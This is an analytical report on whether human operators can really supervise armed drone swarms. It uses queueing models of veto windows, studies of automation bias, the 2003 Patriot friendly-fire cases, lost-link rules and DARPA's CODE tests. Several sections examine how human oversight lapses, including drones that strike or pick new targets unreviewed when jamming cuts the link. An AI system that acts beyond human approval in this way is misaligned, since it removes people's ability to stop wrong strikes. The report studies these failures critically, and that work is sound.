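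Trained crews have made serious mistakes both by accepting an automated system's errors and by rejecting its correct output. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. Soldiers therefore have to recognise when the software is wrong, and teaching them to distrust it would not be enough.

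### Getting an independent judgement

Hiding the label until the operator has judged the picture may help, but Holbrook and colleagues' participants gave their own answer first and still changed it most of the time when the robot contradicted them. The researchers suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals.

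A stricter rule would forbid a strike whenever the operator's first answer differs from the label, instead of inviting the operator to reconsider. Suppose the operator in the earlier example, working without labels, would reject 80% of the wrong targets and approve 90% of the correct ones. The rule would cut wrong strikes from three to one, but it would also block nine or ten correct strikes instead of two. The operator would also have to study every picture properly, which takes time.

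Another remedy is to show the operator how uncertain the software is. In the aircraft experiment, the researchers told each participant in some rounds that the adviser had been tested extensively and in others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the "well-tested" adviser, while comparable members of the public made almost no distinction. Trained people may therefore use information about reliability. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The operator also has to take a confidence score on trust, and a wrong label with a score of 0.97 may be more persuasive than one with no score.

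Planting known errors has more experimental support. Airports already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and telling the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only a tenth of the 250 real displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that did or might contain one, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the Ts in the real displays, with hardly any false reports.

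In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Planted errors in drone supervision would therefore need to resemble the software's real mistakes, which may be unknown when an enemy tries a new disguise. Evidence from other kinds of search is also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier work, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised false alarms as well as detections. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people check each scan.

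The effect of catching one error may also wear off quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents doing computer tasks, some of which had hidden defects. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. The numbers are small, and software work differs from judging targets, but planting one error a week would probably do little to keep an operator alert.

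Planted errors also let an evaluator measure the catch rate without waiting for 1,200 real detections. The system must be unable to strike a planted target. Operators might then assume that the system will cancel their mistakes, so they should not be able to tell a planted alert from a real one.

Becker and colleagues list other experiments that tried to make people search more carefully by showing them which parts of a picture they had not looked at, dividing the display into two, or making them wait before answering. None of these methods removed the tendency to miss rare targets. Having a second person search has produced mixed results.

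Training may be the most practical remedy, but a little of it could make the problem worse. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They estimate that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. The survey compared different people and did not train anyone, so it cannot show what a course would do. Still, a short briefing on what the software can do might make soldiers trust it more without teaching them to spot its mistakes. Practice on images that the detector got wrong would address that skill directly.

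## Engagement tempo: when decisions arrive faster than a person can review them

An operator has to judge each picture correctly and before the weapon hits. Whether there is time depends largely on the engagement tempo, the number of strike decisions arriving per minute. At a faster tempo, more alerts arrive while the operator is busy with earlier ones, and for some of them, much of the veto window passes before anyone looks.

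### The operator as a queue

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes how US Navy researchers applied it to a simulation in which one person defends an oil platform with unmanned aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. Tasks wait in line like customers, and the operator is one of the servers that handle them.

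For an armed swarm, the arrival rate, λ, is the number of alerts per minute. The service rate, μ, is the number of reviews the operator could finish in a minute of constant work. Utilisation, λ/μ, is the share of time the operator is busy, and t is the length of the veto window.

In an example with invented figures, each drone raises one alert every ten minutes, a review takes 12 seconds on average (so μ is 5 per minute), and the veto window is 20 seconds. The model assumes that alerts arrive randomly and independently, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The operator reviews alerts in the order they arrive and never skips one.

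An alert may arrive to find several others ahead of it, and the operator has to finish all of those before starting on the new one. Adding up the probabilities for every possible number of earlier alerts gives a simple formula for the chance that a review ends too late:

P(late) = exp(−(μ − λ)t)

The difference μ − λ is the operator's spare capacity. With ten drones it is 5 − 1 = 4 reviews per minute, and the window is a third of a minute, so the chance is exp(−4/3), or 26%.

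| Drones | Alerts per minute | Utilisation | Average time from alert to decision | Reviews that end too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20% | 15 seconds | 26% |
| 20 | 2 | 40% | 20 seconds | 37% |
| 30 | 3 | 60% | 30 seconds | 51% |
| 40 | 4 | 80% | 60 seconds | 72% |
| 50 | 5 | 100% | grows without limit | nearly all, eventually |

Going from 20 drones to 40 doubles the operator's work but triples the average time to a decision. With 50 drones, the operator has just enough time on average to handle every alert, but the queue still grows without limit because idle minutes can't be used to clear the backlog from later busy periods.

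Even an operator with nothing else to do would be late 19% of the time, because that share of reviews takes longer than 20 seconds. Making review times more consistent would help, but mostly with small swarms. If every review took exactly 12 seconds, the share of late reviews would fall to 9% with ten drones but only to 66% with forty, where most of the delay comes from waiting for the operator.

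The model can also underestimate the operator's workload, because one target may need several decisions. In the Navy simulation, the operator sends a boat to an unknown vessel, identifies the vessel from a picture, sends an underwater vehicle to attack it, and then orders the attack. If half the alerts from forty drones led to a second 12-second decision, six tasks would arrive every minute, but the operator could finish only five.

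### Alerts that arrive together

Suppose the ten drones instead raise their alerts in groups of five, once every five minutes, because five of them pass over the same convoy. The operator still gets one alert a minute on average and is still busy only 20% of the time. But if each review takes exactly 12 seconds, the operator makes the five decisions 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 seconds after the alerts arrive, and only the first is in time. So 80% of the decisions are late, compared with 9% when the same alerts arrive at random.

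Average workload is therefore a poor guide to whether an operator can stop a strike. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that one person helping ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages set no limit on how many robots need help at once or how long they wait.

NASA researchers created bursts of decisions in an experiment with simulated delivery drones. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson describe pilots who each supervised 12 drones while temporary no-fly zones blocked the routes of two or four at a time. The time a pilot took to send the first new route helped predict how demanding they found the work. The researchers link this to the time people need to shift their attention. In an armed swarm, every veto window already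 open would keep running down during that shift. The analysis covers only ten pilots, who gave spoken orders to a researcher at the controls, so their response times are weak evidence of how fast a soldier would be.

### What happens to an unanswered alert

When its operator is overloaded, a drone waits under management by consent but strikes under management by exception. This table applies the illustration to software that labels 92% of objects correctly, assuming the operator never makes a mistake.

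| Drones | Wrong labels per hour | Wrong strikes per hour under exception | Correct strikes per hour delayed beyond 20 seconds under consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 41 |
| 40 | 19 | 14 | 158 |

All the wrong strikes in the table happen because the operator decides too late. Four times as many drones produce about eleven times as many wrong strikes, because there are more wrong labels and the operator catches a smaller share of them.

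Delay is also risky, because the target may drive away or shell friendly troops in the meantime. Unlike a strike on an ambulance, though, losing a target is often reversible, because the army can find it again.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents in business, requires the designer to state how long an action remains reversible. That time sets a limit on how long a request for human review can take to get through the queue. If a request exceeds the limit, the system must refuse the action. "Escalation without a bound is not human oversight; it is deferred autonomy," according to the paper. Applied to drones, the rule would turn management by exception into management by consent whenever the queue became too long.

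Requiring the operator's consent protects people only if the operator keeps reviewing properly. With forty drones, an operator who wanted to answer 90% of alerts within 20 seconds would have to cut the average review from 12 seconds to 5.5. A commander who wanted faster strikes could pressure an operator into reviewing this quickly without changing any rule. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which is about reviewing AI-generated text, argues that review exists in name only once the volume persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity.

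### How busy an operator can be

Cummings and Mitchell cite a drop in performance above about 70% utilisation, which the queue model partly explains. In that model, the average time from alert to decision is the average review time divided by (1 − utilisation), so this time is a little over three times the average review time at 70% utilisation and ten times at 90%.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) recommends a similar margin for maintenance robots. It advises planning for them to be busy no more than 60% to 70% of the time, because close to full load a burst of work or a broken robot can cause enormous delays. These delays don't depend on lapses in attention, so a limit near 70% would make sense even for an operator whose attention never slipped.

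People also slow down when they are busy. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010), 74 people supervised a mixed team of simulated vehicles. The busier the participants were, the longer vehicles waited for attention. Adding this relationship to a computer simulation of the operator made it match the results better and improved its predictions for other mixes of vehicles.

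When an operator is near full load, a small slowdown makes many more decisions late. If being busy lengthened the average review from 12 seconds to 14, the share of late decisions with forty drones would rise from 72% to 91%. At 15 seconds, the queue would grow without limit.

Other researchers have included the operator's recent workload in their queueing models. *Scheduling a Human Channel* (2018) assumes that people perform worse when they have recently been too busy or too idle, and schedules tasks to keep their utilisation between two limits. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) surveys models in which the speed of service depends on how busy the server has recently been. Both are mathematical studies that assume the effect of utilisation, so they can't show what the limits are for a drone operator.

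*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) goes further and prescribes rest. When utilisation after a task exceeds a threshold, the system suggests a break of

rest time = τ × log(current utilisation / best utilisation)

where τ reflects how quickly the effect of recent work fades. With an invented τ of five minutes, bringing utilisation down from 80% to 60% would take a break of 86 seconds. Forty drones would raise almost six more alerts in that time. The break may be worth it if the drones hold their fire, but under management by exception every alert from the first minute or so would pass its deadline unseen.

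When veto windows are short, a 70% limit on the operator's busy time is far too high. In the illustration, an operator supervising 35 drones would be busy 70% of the time, and 61% of reviews would end too late. To keep late reviews below 30%, the operator could supervise only 13 drones and would be idle about three-quarters of the time. A commander would probably see that idle time as spare capacity and assign more drones.

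### The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is a well-documented case of people supervising a weapon with very little time. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, worked with the system for over 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, which uses management by consent, and an automatic mode, which uses management by exception. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

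A US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

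Accounts differ on how long Patriot operators had. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that they had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a range of 10 to 60 seconds for identifying an aircraft, so the shorter figure may describe a different situation or stage. For the Tornado, the British inquiry is more reliable because it had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements.

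A minute should have been enough for a simple review. In the queue model, an otherwise idle operator who needs 12 seconds on average would finish within a minute more than 99% of the time. But the Patriot crew had little information to review. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's identification system had probably lost power. The US military's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

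After that incident, commanders tried to create time for a second look. Units left Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Hawley recounts that the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order that ended the pause also authorised the strike. The first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18.

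A press report in the AI Incident Database, based on a summary from US Central Command, says that a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile, seconds after the first. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close together could create false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. The batteries' agreement was therefore weak evidence that the jet was a missile. Drones running the same detection software over the same convoy could likewise all make the same mistake.

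A low average tempo did not give Patriot crews more time when they needed it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a US government advisory panel, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

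The incidents were a large share of Patriot's few engagements. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts two of 11 engagements, or 18%. *Machine Failing* counts three of 12 because it includes an incident in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar had locked onto it.

Experts disagree about whether more skilled crews would have helped much. Hawley stresses poor preparation and quotes an Army board that considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at keeping track of other aircraft. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the Army bought and developed the software, and doubts that experienced operators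 could have done much with so little time and information. The Tornado case supports both views, because training could have taught the crew to wait when they were unsure but could not have supplied the missing codes.

After the F/A-18 incident, Patriot units could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested. Hawley still considers a high level of automation necessary against a large salvo of missiles, which could overwhelm operators who tried to supervise each shot. That justification rarely applies to a drone attack on a parked truck.

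### Whether sorting, grouping or capping alerts solves the problem

A sensible operator would not work through alerts in strict order. Dropping each alert when its veto window closes avoids spending time on strikes that have already happened. With 40 drones, this cuts the share of alerts that get no decision in time from 72% to 34%. Under management by exception, that still leaves about six wrong strikes an hour, down from 14.

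Sorting alerts by importance shortens the wait for urgent ones. Suppose a quarter of the alerts from forty drones are urgent and go ahead of the rest, but the operator always finishes the current review first. The average wait before an urgent review starts falls from 48 seconds to 12, while the average for other alerts rises to 60. With the 12-second review included, urgent alerts take an average of 24 seconds, still longer than the veto window.

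If software ranks alerts by its own confidence, with the least certain first, an ambulance that it confidently labels a military truck will go to the back of the queue. Ranking by the harm a mistake could do, estimated for example from the number of people nearby, would be safer, but the software may have missed those people too.

Grouping related alerts, or batching, can help an operator keep up with some bursts. An operator might need 20 seconds to review one picture of a whole convoy, rather than 60 seconds for five separate pictures. But a single decision then covers every vehicle, including any ambulance among the trucks. Batching is safest when several drones have reported the same object, because there is only one decision to make.

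Another proposal is to give every decision a minimum time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* calls for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal strike, with exemptions for defences against incoming munitions and waivers for commanders. The advocacy group relies partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Those drivers needed about three seconds for even minimal awareness and kept gaining awareness until about seven, but they had only one road to watch. If reviews average 12 seconds, even an idle operator would miss a five-second deadline 66% of the time, and the rule does not limit how many deadlines can run at once.

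A cap on simultaneous engagements reduces the share of reviews that end too late. If the swarm may have only one strike decision open at a time and drones drop any other alert, no alert waits behind another, and the late share with forty drones falls to 19%. However, the drones then drop 44% of their alerts. With a cap of two, they drop 26%, but 33% of the remaining reviews end too late.

Drones could instead wait to start the veto window until the operator is free. The delay does no harm if the target stays put and the drone has enough battery to circle. This works because the drones wait for the operator, as they would under management by consent, so it gives up much of the speed that made management by exception attractive. An enemy who knew about the cap could also use decoys to keep the operator busy.

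The software has to enforce the cap, because the maze experiments showed that operators are poor at limiting themselves. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) reports that people with eight vehicles often sent too many into the maze near the end, then hurried to get them out in the last minute, often too late.

*Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes robots that limit the queue of requests to their operator by learning when to ask for help and when to continue alone, at the risk of failing. For an armed drone, continuing alone would have to mean searching further or breaking off. If it included striking, drones would strike without human review when the operator was busiest.

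*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with AI agents in organisations, recommends setting a maximum review load for each person. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper also recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. In a drone swarm, those rules could handle route changes but not strikes. No published law or military rule seems to set a comparable limit on simultaneous drone engagements.

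With forty drones, adding a second reviewer cuts the average wait before a review starts from 48 seconds to about two, if each reviewer takes the next alert when free. The share of late reviews falls from 72% to 25%, slightly lower than for one person reviewing alerts from ten drones. More reviewers could reduce it only to 19%, because the remaining late reviews take more than 20 seconds even without a wait. Those alerts need a longer veto window, or a drone that breaks off when nobody has answered. Radio delay would shorten the usable window.

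## Intermittent contact: supervising drones that cannot always be reached

The queue model assumed that alerts reach the operator immediately and that refusals reach the drone immediately. Over a real radio link, both take time, so

time left to decide = veto window − delay on the alert − delay on the stop order

With a 20-second window and a 3-second delay each way, the operator has 14 seconds to decide. In the earlier illustration, an operator with ten drones would finish 39% of reviews too late, up from 26%. With a delay of 10 seconds each way, nobody could stop the strike, however fast they decided. The operator's map also goes out of date, as it did in OFFSET.

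If the link fails before an alert arrives, the operator doesn't know there is a decision to make. If it fails just after, the operator can decide but can't send the decision to the drone. Management by consent protects people in both cases because the drone doesn't fire without the operator's approval. It doesn't protect them if the link fails after the operator has approved a strike and children then walk up to the target.

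Links often fail late in an attack. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months on a team whose pilots each steered one attack drone by video. The drones started to lose contact as they neared the ground, because obstacles blocked the signal from a pilot up to 10 kilometres away. Even without jamming, the last chance to stop a strike may therefore come several seconds before impact.

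### Delay, loss, low bandwidth and radio silence

An operator can allow for a steady delay, but a lost message has to be sent again, which works if the interference is brief. If each message independently has a 90% chance of getting through, the drone's alert and the operator's stop order both arrive 81% of the time, and repeats raise that figure. Jamming is worse because it can block the alert, the stop order and every repeat for all the drones in the area at once.

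Short messages get through on a low-bandwidth link, but pictures may not. *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2012) compares three levels of bandwidth in a search task. People did poorly at the lowest level but well at the middle one, where the system sent a summary of the swarm's state. A summary may be enough to steer a swarm, but it can't replace a thumbnail image when the operator has to judge a target.

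Forces sometimes choose radio silence because transmissions can reveal where people are. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that Russian forces increasingly use drones to find and attack Ukrainian drone pilots and command posts. A drone that isn't transmitting can still receive orders, so its operator could tell it to stop, but without alerts from the drone the operator wouldn't know when to. Unlike with jamming, the operator knows when the silence will start and can limit beforehand where the drone may go and what it may do.

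Relay drones, like the V-BAT in Shield AI's test, also help when a hill or building blocks the signal. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, based on 38 interviews, reports that relays have kept Ukrainian forces in contact under heavy jamming. In a mesh network, any drone can relay for the others. If a message needs three hops and each works 95% of the time, the message arrives 86% of the time. A second, independent route would raise that to 98%, but a jammer near the target could block both.

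Relying on a single relay or network is risky because losing it cuts off every drone that uses it. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked its Starlink satellite internet for Russian users in Ukraine. The block made it harder for Russia to attack Ukrainian supply lines at long range, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

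A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50. But Jajcay notes that a drone on a cable can't easily circle or double back without tangling it. A stop order would reach the drone, but the drone might be unable to circle while the operator took a second look. If forty drones crossed each other's paths, their cables could also tangle with one another.

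### Giving orders through a delay

Neglect benevolence is the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while. It arises because the drones need time after each order to settle into a common movement. Suppose the disagreement between the drones' headings halves every five seconds after an order. After 20 seconds, a sixteenth of it remains. If each new order brings back the full disagreement, an operator who gives an order every five seconds never lets it fall below half.

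In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square to find coloured targets. Each robot took up the ordered heading with a random error, then corrected the error by averaging its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found little. Participants could also order the robots to space themselves evenly.

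Everyone did the task without a delay, with a 10-second delay each way, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted the robots' positions. With the delay, people saw the robots as they had been 10 seconds earlier, and saw the effect of an order 20 seconds after giving it.

| Average | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
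| Coverage of the richest areas (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm (higher is better) | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay led people to give fewer orders, and the swarm held together better, which supports the idea of neglect benevolence. But they found fewer targets, so better cohesion did not make up for the late information.

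Walker and colleagues conclude that the predictions removed the harm from the delay, because the remaining differences were not statistically significant. That is weak evidence with only 21 people, and coverage was still 16% lower than without a delay. The predictions were also easy to make, since the software assumed that each robot would keep its heading and constant speed. An operator of armed drones also needs to know who has just walked up to the target, which can't be predicted by extrapolating the drone's path.

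The best time to give an order is hard to judge. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems. They also gave an algorithm for finding the best time to intervene, which requires calculating how long the swarm would take to settle after an order at each possible time. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (survey, 2018) suggests a simpler estimate based on the time since the last order, how accurately the swarm is following its heading and how well it is holding together.

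People can also learn the timing. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants learned to change a swarm's shape at close to the best time, and displays showing how far the robots had reached agreement could help. Waiting is not always right, though. *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2013) found that a swarm searching among many obstacles and narrow passages needed some human guidance, but that too much made it perform worse.

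These experiments concern steering. An operator who has learned to let the swarm settle might apply the same patience to a drone heading for the wrong truck. A stop order also shouldn't depend on the swarm reaching agreement. Each drone should break off as soon as it receives the order, even if this scatters the formation.

### Telling "no alert" from "no link"

When a drone sends nothing, it may have found nothing or it may be out of contact. In the forty-drone example, the operator gets an average of 20 alerts every five minutes, and the count will often be 16 or 24 by chance. If eight drones lose contact, the average falls to 16, which looks like an ordinary quiet spell. The operator's workload falls too, so a workload monitor would show an improvement. Under management by exception, the eight drones out of contact could be attacking targets that nobody has checked.

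The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a tiny message that each drone sends at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report. The display can then show how long ago each drone was last in contact. Designers must choose how many missed heartbeats should trigger a warning. Suppose forty drones each send one heartbeat a second and random interference blocks 10% of these messages. A warning after three misses in a row would produce about 130 false alarms an hour. Waiting for five misses would cut this to about one an hour, but would use up five seconds of a 20-second veto window before the operator learned that the link was down.

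A heartbeat can get through when a thumbnail image can't, but it shows only that the drone's messages are reaching the operator. To know that messages are also reaching the drone, the operator needs the drone to acknowledge them. If the operator orders a drone to stop and receives no acknowledgement, either the order or the acknowledgement could have been lost, and the operator won't know whether the strike is still going ahead.

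Permission that expires would deal with this better. The drone could attack only while it kept receiving fresh permission, for example every five seconds, so losing the link would stop the attack. But if software renewed the permission automatically, renewal would depend only on a working radio link, and the attack could continue while the operator looked elsewhere.

### What a drone does after losing contact

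Expiring permission is one way to enforce a lost-link rule, which determines what a drone does when radio contact fails. There are four basic rules.

| Lost-link rule | What the drone does | What the operator can still do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to a set place | Give new orders once contact resumes | An enemy can drive the drone away by jamming it |
| Hold | Circles, hovers or lands | Give new orders once contact resumes | The drone uses up its battery or becomes an easy target |
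| Continue without striking | Keeps searching and stores its alerts | Judge the stored alerts later | Targets may escape |
| Continue and strike | Carries out attacks | Nothing until contact resumes | Nobody can stop a wrong strike |

The cheapest drones can't follow all of these rules. Jajcay's team flew drones that could not really hover or linger and had no compass, satellite navigation or inertial navigation to guide them home. The drones fell out of the sky when jamming cut their link.

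Under the first three rules in the table, the drone never starts an attack that a person can't stop. Under "continue and strike", human control depends on who chose the target. If a person chose it before the link was lost, they approved the strike but can no longer cancel it. Ukraine's TFL-1 guidance system can continue by itself if jamming cuts the link after a person has chosen the target, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. In August 2026, the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal also reported that Ukrainian drones could complete their missions after Russian jamming cut them off from the operator.

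If the drone instead selects a new target after losing contact, nobody has approved the strike or can veto it. A system can therefore switch from having a human on the loop to having a human out of the loop during a mission, without anyone changing a setting.

Swarms add a further difficulty, because drones that have lost contact with the operator may still be able to reach one another. Suppose the operator cancels a target and the order reaches thirty of forty drones. The other ten still have the old assignment and could pass it back to a drone that has dropped the target. Every order therefore needs a time stamp, and a cancellation has to override any older instruction that a drone receives from its neighbours.

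### DARPA's CODE programme

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme developed software to let existing military drones work together when an enemy disrupts communications and satellite navigation. *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (DARPA, 2018) states that the aim was for several aircraft to "find, track, identify, and engage targets" under the supervision of one human mission commander.

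DARPA's programme description, *CODE*, sets out a form of management by consent. The aircraft would assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend coordinated actions to the supervisor, who would approve or reject them, so the arrangement needs a working link.

In three weeks of ground and flight tests in Arizona, up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft stood in for strike aircraft. A mission commander gave them objectives and supervised them at first. When communications became degraded or unavailable, the aircraft continued "without live human direction", according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). They navigated, searched and engaged targets protected by simulated air defences. Some targets were planned and others appeared during the mission.

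Before losing contact, the commander could have approved the planned targets, but could have authorised attacks on unexpected targets at most by type. If a new radar appeared during an outage, the aircraft had to determine without the commander whether it fitted their orders. "Supervision" in the programme's aim therefore covers both approving an action and setting objectives for aircraft that later act alone.

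The final demonstration of CODE, in February 2019, used six real Tigershark drones and up to 14 virtual aircraft in four runs. According to DARPA (2019), a drone that lost contact would previously revert to its last programmed mission. With CODE, the aircraft could share information and respond to new targets and threats. This flexibility gives a drone a better chance of completing its mission, but it means the drone makes decisions that no person has reviewed instead of following a plan that a person made.

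DARPA reported that the aircraft achieved their objectives with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. Its accounts of the tests include no figures for wrong engagements, so they are evidence that the aircraft could cooperate, but not that they chose targets correctly. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for, which would fly about ten times as far during an outage of the same length.

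### Whether drones should strike when jammed

Outages are common in combat, although the available figures are rough. Jajcay counted his team's sorties in 2024 and 2025 and found that enemy jamming brought down 31% of them. About 3% failed because nobody had warned the team that its own side would be jamming, and at least another 3% because of interference from other drones. These figures leave out missions that the team declined because it expected interference. The 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) gives a much higher figure of "up to 95%", but this is a Ukrainian unit's claim about its own success.

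Neither figure measures how often a supervisor could have reached each drone in a swarm, and there seems to be no published measurement of this from combat. Jajcay's drones needed constant steering, so a brief outage could destroy them, whereas a drone that flies itself might survive one. Molloy reports that radio links have spread over a wider range of frequencies and that jammers along the front don't cover them all, so an operator might be able to reach some drones in a swarm but not others.

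Supporters of autonomy during outages argue that without it, an enemy could defeat the whole swarm with a jammer. Scott Wierzbanowski, who managed CODE, presented its ability to continue towards mission objectives as a central benefit. Autonomy may also improve accuracy. Jajcay describes pilots who expected to lose the signal near the ground, so they flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and let inertia carry it the rest of the way. This made it much harder to hit something as small as a doorway. Software that kept the drone on the chosen target could put fewer bystanders at risk than an unguided dive.

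The case against a "continue and strike" rule is that supervision would lapse when mistakes are hardest to catch. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the radio link, so a drone may miscalculate its position when nobody can correct it. The enemy is also active nearby and may be using decoys. Under this rule, the enemy can decide when human oversight ends, since turning on a jammer removes the operator's veto.

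In an invented example, jamming cuts off ten of the forty drones for an hour, and they detect 60 objects. If the software labels 92% correctly and the drones attack everything they detect, they make 55 correct strikes and five wrong ones. An operator who could still reach them, had time to check every alert and caught 80% of the errors would reduce the wrong strikes to one. If decoys and poor navigation cut the software's accuracy to 80%, the cut-off drones would make 12 wrong strikes. Drones set to "continue without striking" would make no wrong strikes, but they would miss every correct target unless contact returned in time.

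The case for autonomy is strongest when a drone loses contact seconds before hitting a tank that a person has just approved as a target. It is much weaker when the drone has been out of contact for half an hour and finds a new target. A lost-link rule could allow a drone to finish an attack only on the object that a person approved, and only for a short time afterwards. The software would still have to keep tracking the right object. If the tank passes behind trees and the drone then locks onto a different vehicle, the operator's approval does not cover that vehicle, and the operator cannot see the error while the link is down.

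## What operators of multi-drone systems do in the field

Most military drones still need at least one operator each. In *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Richard Drake writes that running one drone typically takes several people, and that Ukraine is unusual in often managing with one person. In 2023 the US general Michael McCurry called it "kind of a paradox" that the Army's unmanned formations were larger than its manned ones, according to The Droning Company's *Army*.

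Ukraine has strong reasons to want each operator to control more than one drone. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that its frontline units often have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have. Jamming also makes constant steering unreliable. Ukraine is also the best source of evidence from combat.

### Cargo drones and bombers

The simplest system carries supplies. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map, and software plans a route for each drone so that they don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes of the mission.

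The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, doubled their deliveries within a month of using the system. The ministry does not say how many deliveries the battalion made before, whether it also received more drones, or how many drones each operator handles. InternetUA reports that the operator sees all of them on one screen. It also repeats a regional military recruitment office's claim that the system reduces operators' workload, but the office offers no measurements.

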